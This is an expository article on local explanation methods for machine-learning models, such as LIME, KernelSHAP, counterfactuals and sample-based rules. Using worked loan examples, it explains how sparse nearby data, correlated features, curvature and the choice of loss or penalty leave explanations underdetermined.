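# Choosing Among Local Explanations When Nearby Data Are Sparse: Loss Functions and Priors

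## Explaining one prediction from nearby instances

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. To produce one, an analyst usually collects similar inputs, records the model's output on each, and fits a much simpler model, typically a weighted sum of a few features, to those outputs. The simple model's coefficients serve as the explanation. The procedure uses only the original model's inputs and outputs, so it works on almost any model. Its best-known version is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). More than 21,000 papers had cited the original description of LIME by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method and its many variants.

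A lender uses a model to score loan applications between 0 and 1, and approves those that score 0.7 or more. One applicant is refused with a score of 0.30 and wants to know why. The scoring model is the *black-box model*, which the analyst knows only through its inputs and outputs. The refused application is the *explained instance*. *Nearby instances* are similar applications, each paired with its black-box score. They may be real applications from the lender's files or copies of the applicant's form with some entries altered. The analyst fits a simple model, the *surrogate*, to these scores. The number the surrogate assigns to each feature is that feature's *attribution*. An attribution of −0.33 for debt means that, near this application, having this applicant's debt instead of a typical applicant's lowers the score by about 0.33. The attribution describes the lender's model and does not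 show whether the debt makes the applicant less likely to repay.

### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which represents the instance being explained as a string of ones, with one digit per feature. Changing a one to a zero replaces that feature's value. In a table, the replacement may be a value drawn from some distribution or a fixed reference value. In a text, a word may be deleted, and in an image, a "superpixel" (a patch of similar adjoining pixels) may be greyed out. LIME draws many strings of ones and zeros at random, builds the altered input that each one describes, and queries the black-box model for its output.

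Next, each altered input gets a weight from a *kernel*, a function that gives closer instances more influence on the fit. LIME's kernel is

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the explained instance $x$ and the altered input $z$, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which the analyst has to choose. LIME then looks for the surrogate $g$ that minimises

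$$\sum_{i} \pi_x(z_i)\,\bigl(f(z_i) - g(z_i')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $f(z_i)$ is the black-box model's output on the $i$-th altered input, and $z_i'$ is the string of ones and zeros that represents that input. The sum is the *loss function*, which measures how badly the surrogate matches the black-box model, giving the most weight to errors on close instances. The term $\Omega(g)$ is a *penalty* on complicated surrogates, regardless of how well they fit.

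Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the loan form has just two entries, income and debt, and that the kernel weight halves with each entry altered. Four queries then cover every case:

| Nearby instance | Income | Debt | Black-box score | Kernel weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | applicant's | applicant's | 0.30 | 1 |
| Income altered | typical | applicant's | 0.50 | 0.5 |
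| Debt altered | applicant's | typical | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Both altered | typical | typical | 0.90 | 0.25 |

With no penalty, the best-fitting linear surrogate has an intercept of 0.86 and weights of −0.23 on the applicant's income and −0.33 on the debt. The fit is close but not exact. Altering income alone adds 0.20 and altering debt alone adds 0.30, but altering both adds 0.60, and no weighted sum can reproduce the extra 0.10. Because the kernel gives distant instances less weight, the surrogate fits them less closely, missing the original application by about 0.01 and the doubly altered one by about 0.04.

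Real forms have many more entries, which is why the penalty is there. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can take in an explanation that gives weight to hundreds or thousands of features. Their penalty is infinite for any surrogate that uses more than $K$ features, with $K$ set by the analyst. Finding the exact optimum is intractable, so they approximate it. They select $K$ features with the lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of coefficients and drives many of them to zero, and then set the coefficients of those features by ordinary weighted least squares. As *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes, LIME's standard software instead fits the final coefficients by ridge regression, which penalises their squared size and shrinks them without removing any. In both cases the penalty, whatever its purpose, also affects which surrogate is chosen.

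### How KernelSHAP changes the weights

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, regarded LIME's choice of kernel and penalty as heuristic and derived replacements from game theory. Their method, KernelSHAP, fits the same kind of linear surrogate by weighted least squares but drops the penalty and gives an altered input that keeps $k$ of the $M$ original features the weight

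$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

With four features, an input that keeps one or three of them gets a weight of 0.25, and an input that keeps two gets 0.125. The weight no longer falls steadily with distance from the explained instance, since nearly complete and nearly empty inputs count equally. When $k$ is 0 or $M$, the weight is infinite, so the surrogate has to match the black-box model exactly on the original input and on the input with everything replaced. The resulting coefficients are Shapley values. Each is the average change in output when a feature's own value is put back, over every order in which the features could be put back. In the loan example they are −0.25 for income and −0.35 for debt, which add up to the full drop in output from 0.90 to 0.30. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attributions meet a short list of conditions, including this exact match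 with the model's output. The proof assumes some way of representing a missing feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, that different representations produce different Shapley values, so the analyst still has to choose a representation.

### Why nearby instances may be few

Queries often take time or money and are limited in number, so an analyst can't always make more of them. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered inputs to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining a prediction by Inception, an image-recognition network, took about ten minutes. Zhao and colleagues, who built a Bayesian version of LIME, timed a later Inception model on one photograph and found that the time grew in proportion to the number of queries. A limit of 20 seconds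 allowed about 100 queries, few enough that repeated runs gave noticeably different explanations. That number is specific to one network and set-up, and faster hardware would raise it, but the proportionality applies more widely, so any deadline or budget limits the number of queries.

Sometimes the analyst cannot query the model and has only a fixed sample of its past inputs and outputs. Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023) consider this case in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*. It can arise when privacy or security rules forbid access, bandwidth is limited, or the explanation must appear in real time on the user's own device. For example, an outside auditor may have a lender's decision log but be unable to query its scoring system.

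Other analysts restrict themselves to real records by choice. A program that alters entries independently will eventually produce a 21-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The black-box model returns a score for that applicant too, but nothing in its training data constrained the score, and Sarpong and Commey call such unrealistic inputs a common source of misleading attributions. Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023) avoid them in *Explaining any black box model using real data* by fitting the surrogate to existing data. Another method, MAPLE, uses an ensemble of decision trees to weight each real training record. However, unusual cases have few real neighbours. A lender may have thousands of salaried applicants on file but only four who are self-employed, recently bankrupt and earning well.

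How many instances count as few also depends on the number of features. An instance with 20 entries, each either kept or replaced, has more than a million possible altered forms. A linear surrogate for an image cut into 60 superpixels has 61 numbers to estimate, 60 attributions and a constant, and 50 queries are too few to determine them. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues kept every feature only when there were more queries than features, and otherwise limited the explanation to five features.

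### Underdetermination

An explanation is *underdetermined* when the data fit at least one incompatible rival equally well. The term comes from the philosophy of science, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits one orange and eight apples just as well as two oranges and six apples.

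Philosophers distinguish two kinds of underdetermination. *Holist* underdetermination arises when a prediction fails, because the error may lie in the hypothesis or in any background assumption used to make the prediction. If a surrogate misjudges the next loan application, its attributions may be wrong, but the error may equally lie in the assumption that a weighted sum is good enough near this applicant, in the kernel width, or in the values used as "typical". *Contrastive* underdetermination arises when the same evidence supports rival hypotheses equally. Suppose the analyst in the loan example had only the first and last rows of the table, the original application and the one with both entries altered. Any two attributions that add up to −0.60 would fit perfectly, so one surrogate could attribute the whole refusal to income and another to debt. Choosing among such rivals is mostly a contrastive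 problem, though the background assumptions determine which rivals are considered.

Rival explanations must also answer the same question. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a study of explanations of small neural networks, defines two explanations as incompatible if they share a goal and a strategy for simplifying the model but describe different computations. The income-only and debt-only surrogates meet this definition. Strictly speaking, the LIME and KernelSHAP attributions for the full table do not, because they differ in how the two methods weight the same four scores. Sarpong and Commey make the same distinction, arguing that a disagreement between methods built on different assumptions reflects the assumptions and provides little information about the model.

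*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes underdetermination from estimation error, where the explanation changes with the sample or random seed, and from misspecification, where even the best available explanation fits badly. The LIME paper gives an example of misspecification. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of superpixels will explain the label, because the tone is in all of them.

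Philosophers call underdetermination *transient* if more data could resolve it and *permanent* if not. The tie between income and debt is transient if the analyst can make one more query with only the debt changed. If the analyst can use only the lender's files, and income and debt are perfectly correlated across all records, the tie is permanent because no number of further records will separate the two. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, so the separate attributions of income and debt are not identifiable from those files.

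Two explanations can fit the data equally well without being equally reasonable. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued, against the more dramatic claims about underdetermination, that evidence and the ordinary principles of good reasoning may together favour one explanation where evidence and logic alone do not. One reply, based on W. V. O. Quine's view, is that those principles are themselves beliefs and so also open to revision. A similar problem arises on a smaller scale in explaining a loan refusal, where the analyst needs a reason besides the scores to favour income or debt and will have to defend that reason too.

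### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics offers a way to write that extra something down. The *prior* is a probability distribution over the candidate explanations, fixed before the analyst sees the nearby instances. The *likelihood* of a candidate is the probability it gives to the outputs that the analyst then observes. The *posterior* is the distribution after the update, and Bayes' rule gives it:

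$$P(h \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{j} P(\text{data} \mid h_j)\,P(h_j)}.$$

In words, multiply each candidate's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescale so that the results add up to 1.

The likelihood describes uncertainty in the explanation, which only approximates the black-box model. The model itself returns the same score every time for the same form. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds a random error term to the surrogate to represent its mismatch with the model.

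Suppose that one feature, either income, debt or years in the current job, dominates the score near a second refused applicant. From experience with similar scoring models, the analyst gives these features prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being the dominant one. The first query alters income and debt together, and the score jumps. The probability of a jump is 0.8 if either income or debt dominates and 0.1 if job tenure does. Multiplying the priors by these probabilities gives 0.40, 0.24 and 0.02, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.66, gives posterior probabilities of about 0.61, 0.36 and 0.03. The query makes job tenure very unlikely to be the dominant feature, but it leaves the ratio of income to debt at five to three because the jump was equally probable under both.

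A second query changes only the debt, and the score barely moves. That result has a probability of 0.9 if income or job tenure dominates and 0.2 if debt does. Updating again gives probabilities of about 0.85 for income, 0.11 for debt and 0.04 for job tenure. Without this second query, the analyst's preference for income over debt would have come entirely from the prior.

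## Why a few instances fit several explanations

Take a black-box model with two numerical features, A and B. The analyst has one nearby instance, 2 units higher than the explained instance in A and 1 unit higher in B, and the model's output on it is 2 higher. A linear surrogate that matches the model at the explained instance needs only two numbers: $a$, the change in output per unit of A, and $b$, the change per unit of B. It fits the nearby instance exactly when

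$$2a + b = 2.$$

One equation cannot fix two unknowns. The pair $(a, b) = (1, 0)$ satisfies it and attributes the whole rise in output to A, but $(0, 2)$ also satisfies it and attributes the whole rise to B. The pair $(0.5, 1)$ splits the rise evenly. Even the direction of an effect is undetermined, since $(2, -2)$ also fits, with A adding 4 and B taking away 2. The exact fits are the pairs $(a,\ 2-2a)$ for any number $a$, which form a straight line on which the loss function is zero everywhere. Ridge and lasso penalties each select a different point on this line.

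The rival surrogates differ only in what they predict for inputs that the analyst has not yet tried:

| Surrogate $(a, b)$ | Predicted change at (2, 1) | Predicted change at (4, 2) | Predicted change at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1) | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| (2, −2) | 2 | 4 | −2 |

Suppose the analyst obtains a second instance, (4, 2), where the output is 4 higher. Its equation, $4a + 2b = 4$, is the first one doubled, so it rules out none of the competing explanations. An instance at (0, 1) where the output is 1 higher would instead give $b = 1$ and therefore $a = 0.5$. Determining both attributions takes instances in two different directions from the explained instance, however many lie along a single line through it.

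Attributions can also tie when none of them fits the data exactly. If the output had risen by 5 at (4, 2), no linear surrogate could match both instances, and the analyst would learn that the model curves. With equal weights, the squared error would then be lowest for every attribution on another line, $2a + b = 2.4$, which runs through (1.2, 0) and (0, 2.4).

### The null space

The same thing happens with any number of features. Let $X$ be a table with one row per nearby instance and one column per feature, holding the differences from the explained instance, and let $\beta$ be the list of attributions. The surrogate's predictions are then $X\beta$. If some non-zero list $v$ has $Xv = 0$, then

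$$X(\beta + v) = X\beta + Xv = X\beta.$$

Adding $v$ changes the attributions but not the predictions on the nearby instances, so the fit stays the same. In the two-feature example, $v$ is (1, −2) or any multiple of it, since raising $a$ by 1 and lowering $b$ by 2 does not change $2a + b$. The set of all such lists is the *null space* of $X$. Its dimension is the number of features minus the number of independent rows, meaning rows that are not combinations of the others. The null space therefore contains more than zero whenever there are fewer independent instances than features. In the earlier image example, with 61 unknowns and 50 queries, the explanation can change in at least 11 independent directions without changing the fit.

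Changing the kernel does not help, because adding $v$ alters none of the errors that the kernel weights. The algebra shows the problem as a division by zero. Zhao and colleagues write the unpenalised weighted estimate as

$$\hat\beta = (X^{\top} W X)^{-1} X^{\top} W y,$$

where $W$ holds the kernel weights and $y$ the outputs. For the single instance (2, 1) with weight 1, the matrix to invert has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). Its determinant is $4 \times 1 - 2 \times 2 = 0$, so it has no inverse. Including (4, 2) only multiplies the matrix by a constant, whereas including (0, 1) with weight $w$ raises the determinant to $4w$. The version of LIME's formula that Slack and colleagues use adds 1 to each diagonal entry of this matrix before inverting it, which is a ridge penalty. The inverse then always exists, so the program prints one tidy set of attributions whether or not the data determine it.

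The first instance determines $2a + b$, but not $a$ or $b$ separately. In general, the data determine a weighted sum of attributions if its weights are a linear combination of the rows of $X$. An analyst with only (2, 1) can therefore report the joint effect of the two changes but has no grounds for dividing it between them.

### Features that move together

Exact ties are easy to detect by counting independent rows. Near-ties are more common and harder to notice. Suppose the second instance is (4, 2.1) instead of (4, 2). The two rows are now independent and the equations have a single solution, but the solution depends heavily on the last digit of the output:

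| Output change at (4, 2.1) | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4.2 | 0 | 2 |

A difference of 0.2 in an output change of about 4 moves the whole effect from A to B. If the true change is 4.1, the surrogates (1, 0) and (0, 2) each miss it by 0.1, so their loss is barely higher than the exact solution's. Even a weak penalty could then determine which surrogate is chosen.

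This happens because A and B rise together in both instances. In ordinary regression with two features, a correlation of $r$ between them multiplies the variance of each estimated coefficient by $1/(1-r^2)$, which is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99. Real records often have correlations of this size, for example between income and credit limit. Altering entries independently removes the correlation but also produces implausible applicants, which is why some analysts use only real records.

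### Curved models and random samples

In the loan example, altering income raised the score by 0.20, altering debt raised it by 0.30, and altering both raised it by 0.60, which is 0.1 more than the sum of the separate changes. Curvature can explain the extra 0.1, but measurement noise can't, because the black-box model has none. Suppose the analyst can make only three of the four queries and fits a linear surrogate with a constant, which matches any three of them exactly. Querying the original application, the one with income altered and the one with both altered gives attributions of −0.20 for income and −0.40 for debt, so debt matters twice as much as income in this sample. Replacing the income query with the debt query gives −0.30 for each. If the scoring model were a plain weighted sum, every choice of three queries would give the same attributions.

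Each of these samples has one best surrogate, so the disagreement between them is strictly estimation error rather than a tie. The distinction matters little to an applicant who receives a single explanation, because another sample of the same kind would have produced a different one.

Random sampling also caused the inconsistent runs that Zhao and colleagues saw with 100 queries. They ran the explanation three times on a photograph that the Inception network had labelled "Bernese mountain dog". Each time, they marked the four superpixels that contributed most towards the label and the four that contributed most against it. The marks differed noticeably between runs, although only the random choice of superpixels to grey out had changed. Because this example covers only one photograph, it can't establish how often such differences occur.

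Slack and colleagues explained one prediction on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, first with 100 perturbations (altered inputs) and then with 2,000, and LIME's two sets of attributions contradicted each other. Their Bayesian version, BayesLIME, adds a *credible interval* to each attribution, a range that contains it with a stated posterior probability. At 100 perturbations the intervals overlapped, so the data did not show which feature mattered most. At 2,000 they were narrow enough that the feature "Female" clearly ranked first. LIME's ranking at 100 perturbations was little better than a guess, but LIME's output did not show this.

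The number of features affects how many queries are enough. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, used LIME without any penalty to explain a neural network that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices and forms, querying it with between 100 and 8,000 altered copies of each page. They measured consistency by the rank correlation between the attributions from repeated runs, which is 1 when the order of the regions is identical. It averaged 0.975 when they cut the page into a 4 × 4 grid and 0.432 with Quickshift, a standard superpixel algorithm that splits text and layout into many irregular pieces. Those two methods differ in the shape of the regions as well as their number, so a series of finer grids gives a cleaner comparison. With each block of text as one region and the rest of the page as another, the correlation was 0.875. Dividing the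 rest of the page by a 10 × 10 grid lowered it to 0.763, and a 30 × 10 grid lowered it to 0.615. Extra queries improved consistency under every method, but more slowly where there were more regions.

Consistent attributions may still describe the model badly. On the 4 × 4 grid, the surrogate accounted for only about half of the variation in the network's output. Large regions can also hide the cause, since each region gets a single attribution. Many of the scanned pages carry identification codes that the network uses as a shortcut. In a check of 60 pages, the text-block version ranked the code first on 15. On those 15 pages, SLIC, another superpixel algorithm, ranked it among the top five regions only 5 times. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to superpixels that merge the small code with the surrounding background.

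KernelSHAP adds further randomness because it usually represents a missing feature with values from randomly selected background records. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs on the same model and the same refused loan application that had no top-three feature in common. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest.

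That case is not typical of its dataset, German Credit, where the feature that ranked first on average also ranked first in about 96% of individual runs. On a larger credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, with the same type of neural network and 100 background records, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs, although the attributions had changed little by the usual measure of distance. Hwang and colleagues suggest that several features had nearly equal attributions, so small shifts reordered them. Such shifts can change which features appear in a list of the "top three reasons". Replacing the random background with a fixed summary made the runs agree more closely, but on this dataset the summary's top-three lists often differed from those computed with the full background data.

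One response to curvature is to shrink the neighbourhood until the model looks linear inside it. *LAMP* (2025), which fits linear surrogates to the behaviour of large language models, notes that discarding $k$ of $n$ samples for being too far away reduces the error from curvature but multiplies the variance by about $n/(n-k)$, so discarding half the samples doubles it. A narrow kernel has a similar effect without discarding anything. With LIME's kernel, an instance three kernel widths away has a weight of $e^{-9}$, so about 8,000 such instances together carry as much weight as one at the explained instance. A large sample may therefore contain few instances that noticeably affect the fit. *Green LIME* (2025), which uses the statistical theory of experimental design to select queries, notes that many of LIME's samples are irrelevant for this reason.

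Changing the width can reverse an explanation. *Regional Explanations* (2026) trained a random forest on 80% of the German Credit data and computed LIME coefficients for the remaining applicants at two slightly different widths. A fifth of the coefficients changed sign between the two. If the model were exactly linear, an unpenalised fit with enough independent instances would give the same coefficients at any width, so reversals like these suggest curvature, scarce data or both.

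Explanations can vary from run to run because of too few rows, correlated features, curvature or chance, and the variation looks the same in each case. Knab and colleagues point out that the person receiving an explanation cannot tell which part of the process causes the variation, or whether it comes from the black-box model itself. Agreement between runs is also ambiguous, because refitting the same records with the same penalty gives an identical answer every time, even when the records are consistent with many other explanations.

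### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the decision, usually the smallest such change. If the analyst derives it from an ambiguous surrogate, the counterfactual is ambiguous too. Suppose that the two-feature model rejects an application and would accept it if the output were 1 higher. Under the attributions (1, 0), the applicant should raise A by 1, whereas under (0, 2), the applicant should raise B by 0.5. If the correct attributions are (0.5, 1), either change raises the output by only 0.5, and the application is rejected again.

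An analyst who knows the black-box model completely may still be left with more than one answer. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) work through a classifier with three yes-or-no features. In loan terms, it approves anyone who has a guarantor and anyone who has both a steady job and savings. An applicant with only a steady job could qualify by acquiring savings or by finding a guarantor. Each is a single change, so neither is closer than the other. A complete answer lists both, but in larger models the number of equally close alternatives can grow exponentially.

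The statements about savings and the guarantor are both true, so they don't compete as (1, 0) and (0, 2) do, and the analyst chooses which to report. When data are sparse, the two problems combine, because an analyst who has never seen an applicant with both a job and savings doesn't know that savings would have been enough.

Asking for reasons drawn from the applicant's own details can produce several answers or none. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) uses the example of a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. If the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, it chooses the mountain. Any other temperature would have changed that decision, and so would any other activity, so the decision has two separate necessary reasons. If the weather is freezing and the friend likes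 reading, it chooses the cinema. That decision has no necessary reason, because for each detail, and for both together, some alternative still leads to the cinema. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can at once return a reason for every decision, draw it from the instance's own values, and guarantee that any change to those values alone would change the decision.

### Rules

The same difficulty arises with rules. A rule explains a decision by a *sufficient condition*, a set of feature values for which every matching input gets that decision. The condition is *minimal* if dropping any value would make it insufficient. Testing a condition on every possible input to a black-box model takes exponentially many queries, so analysts often test it on a sample.

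Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, give a small example of what can go wrong. Put in loan terms, the classifier approves everyone without a recent default and ignores home ownership:

| Recent default | Owns a home | Decision | In the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | approve | yes |
| no | yes | approve | yes |
| yes | no | refuse | yes |
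| yes | yes | refuse | no |

In the sample, "no recent default" and "owns a home" are each a minimal sufficient condition for approval, so either could explain why the lender approved the homeowner without a default. "Owns a home" is sufficient because the only homeowner in the sample obtained a loan. However, the classifier never uses home ownership, and the sample lacks the one instance that would refute this rule.

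Two conditions can each be sufficient, as when a lender approves anyone with either advantage. The disagreement is over whether owning a home is enough for approval, and this sample contains no evidence about that.

Cooper and Amgoud propose preferring conditions with wider coverage, meaning those that apply to more instances. This gives the right answer here, since two applicants in the sample have no default and only one owns a home. But in another of their examples, a classifier with four yes-or-no features returns 1 when the first two are both present or when the last two are, and the analyst has six instances. For an input with all four features present, the sample supports both the true condition "third and fourth present" and the false condition "first present". Each covers two instances, so coverage gives no reason to prefer the true one.

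Dependence between features increases the number of rules that fit, much as correlation increases the number of surrogates that fit almost equally well. Suppose a classifier uses only its eleventh feature, but in every possible input that feature is present exactly when at least five of the other ten are. The presence of any five of those ten is then a minimal sufficient condition for the classifier's prediction, which gives 252 rules in addition to the obvious one. Cooper and Amgoud use a general version of this case to show that the number of rules can grow exponentially with the number of features. Their coverage criterion, applied to all possible inputs, discards the 252 rules and keeps the one that describes the classifier directly. More data could not rule out the 252, because they hold for every possible input.

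### Properties that rules from a sample cannot combine

An analyst might hope for a procedure that always returns a well-behaved set of rules from whatever sample is to hand. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, proved that several natural requirements on such a procedure conflict. Four of them are:

- *Feasibility*: an explanation consists of feature values that the explained instance actually has.
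- *Success*: every instance in the sample gets at least one explanation.
- *Irreducibility*: an explanation contains no value that it could drop and still hold throughout the sample.
- *Coherence*: explanations of two different decisions never both apply to the same possible input.

No procedure can satisfy all four on every sample, and three instances are enough to prove it. In a loan example, the lender approves a homeowner with no recent default, refuses a renter with a recent default, and refers a renter with no recent default to a human officer. The only irreducible explanation of the approval is "owns a home", since "no recent default" also fits the applicant referred to the officer. The only irreducible explanation of the refusal is "recent default". A homeowner with a recent default would meet both conditions, so the explanations would imply that the lender both approves and refuses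 that applicant.

The theorem lists five incompatible combinations in all. The others involve *Validity*, which requires that no instance in the sample meets the condition but gets a different decision, and several requirements about completeness and growing samples:

| Properties that cannot all hold | Source of the conflict |
|---|---|
| Feasibility, Success, Coherence, Irreducibility | Short conditions for different decisions can overlap on an unseen input |
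| Feasibility, Coherence, Completeness (return every condition that holds in the sample) | The full list includes the overlapping conditions |
| Strong Irreducibility, Strong Completeness (versions of the two properties that refer to all possible inputs) | The full list of true conditions includes ones with superfluous values |
| Feasibility, Validity, Success, Irreducibility, Monotonicity (a larger sample never removes an explanation) | A new instance can refute a short condition |
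| Feasibility, Validity, Success, Irreducibility, Counter-Monotonicity (a larger sample never adds an explanation) | A longer condition has to replace the refuted one |

One extra instance is enough to produce the last two conflicts. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who rents and approves one who owns a home, and neither has a co-signer. "Rents" is the only minimal explanation of the refusal. If the lender then approves a renter who has a co-signer, "rents" no longer explains the refusal, and the minimal explanation becomes "rents and has no co-signer". Anyone who wants short explanations from a small sample has to accept that new data may rule out some and add others.

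Amgoud and colleagues would keep Success, because the law may entitle people to an explanation, and Coherence, because incoherent explanations include false ones. They would give up Irreducibility. Their test on a dataset of 101 zoo animals shows how long explanations can then become. The short explanations are "gives milk" for classifying the antelope as a mammal and "has feathers" for classifying the crow as a bird. These are incoherent in the technical sense, because nothing in the data rules out a feathered animal that gives milk. One coherent method keeps only conditions that conflict with no other condition the sample supports. Its explanation for the antelope lists 14 of the 16 recorded features, including the absence of venom and the number of legs. Dropping any one of them would bring back a conflict.

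Amgoud and colleagues' other solution is to fit a decision tree that classifies all 101 animals correctly and explain that instead. The antelope's explanation is again "gives milk", and the crow's becomes "has feathers and gives no milk". Both are short, and they cannot conflict. However, many functions agree with the black-box model on every animal in the data but disagree with it, and with one another, on other animals. Choosing this tree determines how a feathered animal that gives milk is classified, and they acknowledge that the choice is essentially arbitrary.

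## Choosing by loss function

The usual way to choose among surrogates is to take the one with the lowest loss. This cannot distinguish between surrogates that fit the sample exactly, as several do in the two-feature example with its single instance at (2, 1). They all have zero loss under squared error, absolute error, or any other loss that measures only fit. Something else has to break the tie, such as more data or a penalty, which acts like a prior.

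When no surrogate fits exactly, the best surrogate depends on the loss. With a second instance at (4, 2) and an output change of 5, squared error was lowest along the line $2a + b = 2.4$. Absolute error is lowest along $2a + b = 2.5$, which fits the second instance exactly and misses the first by 0.5. Worst-case error, the largest miss on any instance, is lowest along $2a + b = 2.33$, where the surrogate misses both instances by a third. The choice of loss therefore determines how to trade an error on one instance against an error on another, but each loss still leaves a whole line of equally good pairs $(a, b)$, so it doesn't determine how to divide the effect between A and B.

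### Five slopes for one curve

With a single feature, the tie disappears and the effect of the loss is easier to see. Suppose the black-box model is $f(x) = x^3$, the instance to explain is $x = 0$, and the neighbourhood is uniform between −1 and 1. The surrogate is a line through 0, $g(x) = ax$. Even with unlimited data, the best slope depends on the loss.

Under squared error, the quantity to minimise is

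$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x^3 - ax)^2\right] = \frac{1}{7} - \frac{2a}{5} + \frac{a^2}{3}.$$

Its derivative, $-\tfrac{2}{5} + \tfrac{2a}{3}$, is zero at $a = 0.6$.

Under absolute error, the calculation has two parts. For a slope between 0 and 1, the curve runs below the line until $x = \sqrt{a}$ and above it afterwards. The negative side mirrors the positive side, so the average error is

$$\int_0^{\sqrt{a}} (ax - x^3)\,dx + \int_{\sqrt{a}}^1 (x^3 - ax)\,dx = \frac{a^2}{2} - \frac{a}{2} + \frac{1}{4},$$

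which is lowest at $a = 0.5$.

The worst-case error for slope $a$ is the larger of two errors: $1 - a$, at the end of the range, and $\tfrac{2a}{3}\sqrt{a/3}$, at $x = \sqrt{a/3}$. Raising the slope shrinks the first and enlarges the second, so the best slope makes them equal. That happens at $a = 0.75$, where both are 0.25.

*Gradient matching* compares slopes instead of outputs. It minimises the average of $(3x^2 - a)^2$, where $3x^2$ is the slope of the curve at $x$. The best $a$ is the average of $3x^2$ over the neighbourhood, which is 1. Each of the four losses is lowest at a different slope:

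| Slope $a$ | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Worst-case error | Mean squared gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.143 | 1.000 | 1.800 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.026 | 0.500 | 1.050 |
| 0.6 | 0.130 | 0.023 | 0.400 | 0.960 |
| 0.75 | 0.156 | 0.030 | 0.250 | 0.863 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.076 | 0.385 | 0.800 |

The slope of 0 is the curve's derivative at the explained instance. An analyst who reported it would conclude that $x$ has no local effect, while one who used gradient matching would report an effect of 1. Neither has made a mistake, because the derivative is the instantaneous rate of change at 0 and the gradient-matching slope is the average steepness between −1 and 1.

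The choice of loss function matters less in some problems. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) compared squared and absolute error in a different local method, using simulated data where one feature changes the effect of others. Both losses revealed this interaction, but squared error exaggerated the differences because it is more sensitive to large errors.

With sparse data, the effect of a loss also depends on which instances the analyst has. Suppose there are only two, at $x = 0.5$ and $x = 1$, with outputs of 0.125 and 1. The best slope is 0.75 under worst-case error, 0.85 under squared error and 1 under absolute error. Absolute error gave the smallest of the four slopes on the full neighbourhood but gives the largest of the three here.

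Gradient matching is missing from that comparison because the analyst has only outputs, not gradients. The gradient at even one point would break the tie between A and B by giving a separate slope for every feature, information that a loss function cannot supply.

### Eight methods in one framework

Published explanation methods seldom present themselves as choices of loss. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular ones can nevertheless take the same form, which they call local function approximation:

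$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

Here $x_0$ is the explained instance, $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of surrogates, and $\xi$ is random noise, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$, that alters $x_0$ to produce nearby instances. The loss $\ell$ must be *valid*, meaning that its average is zero exactly when the surrogate and the black-box model agree throughout the neighbourhood. (Gradient matching is valid up to a constant, because two functions with the same slopes can differ in height.) If the neighbourhood consists of only the analyst's few instances, every surrogate that agrees with the black-box model on those instances has an average loss of zero under any valid loss, so these surrogates tie.

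All eight methods use a linear surrogate but differ in the noise and the loss. Three of them add Gaussian noise to the input. C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features, fits the surrogate to the model's outputs by squared error. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradient over the noisy inputs. This amounts to gradient matching because the mean minimizes the total squared distance to the values averaged. As the noise shrinks to zero, SmoothGrad approaches Vanilla Gradients, which is the gradient at the instance.

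Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input multiply the whole input by a random factor and then match gradients. The factor ranges from 0 to 1 in Integrated Gradients and stays very close to 1 in Gradient × Input. LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion switch features on and off and use squared error. LIME and KernelSHAP differ in their kernels, which the framework treats as part of the neighbourhood. Occlusion removes one feature at a time.

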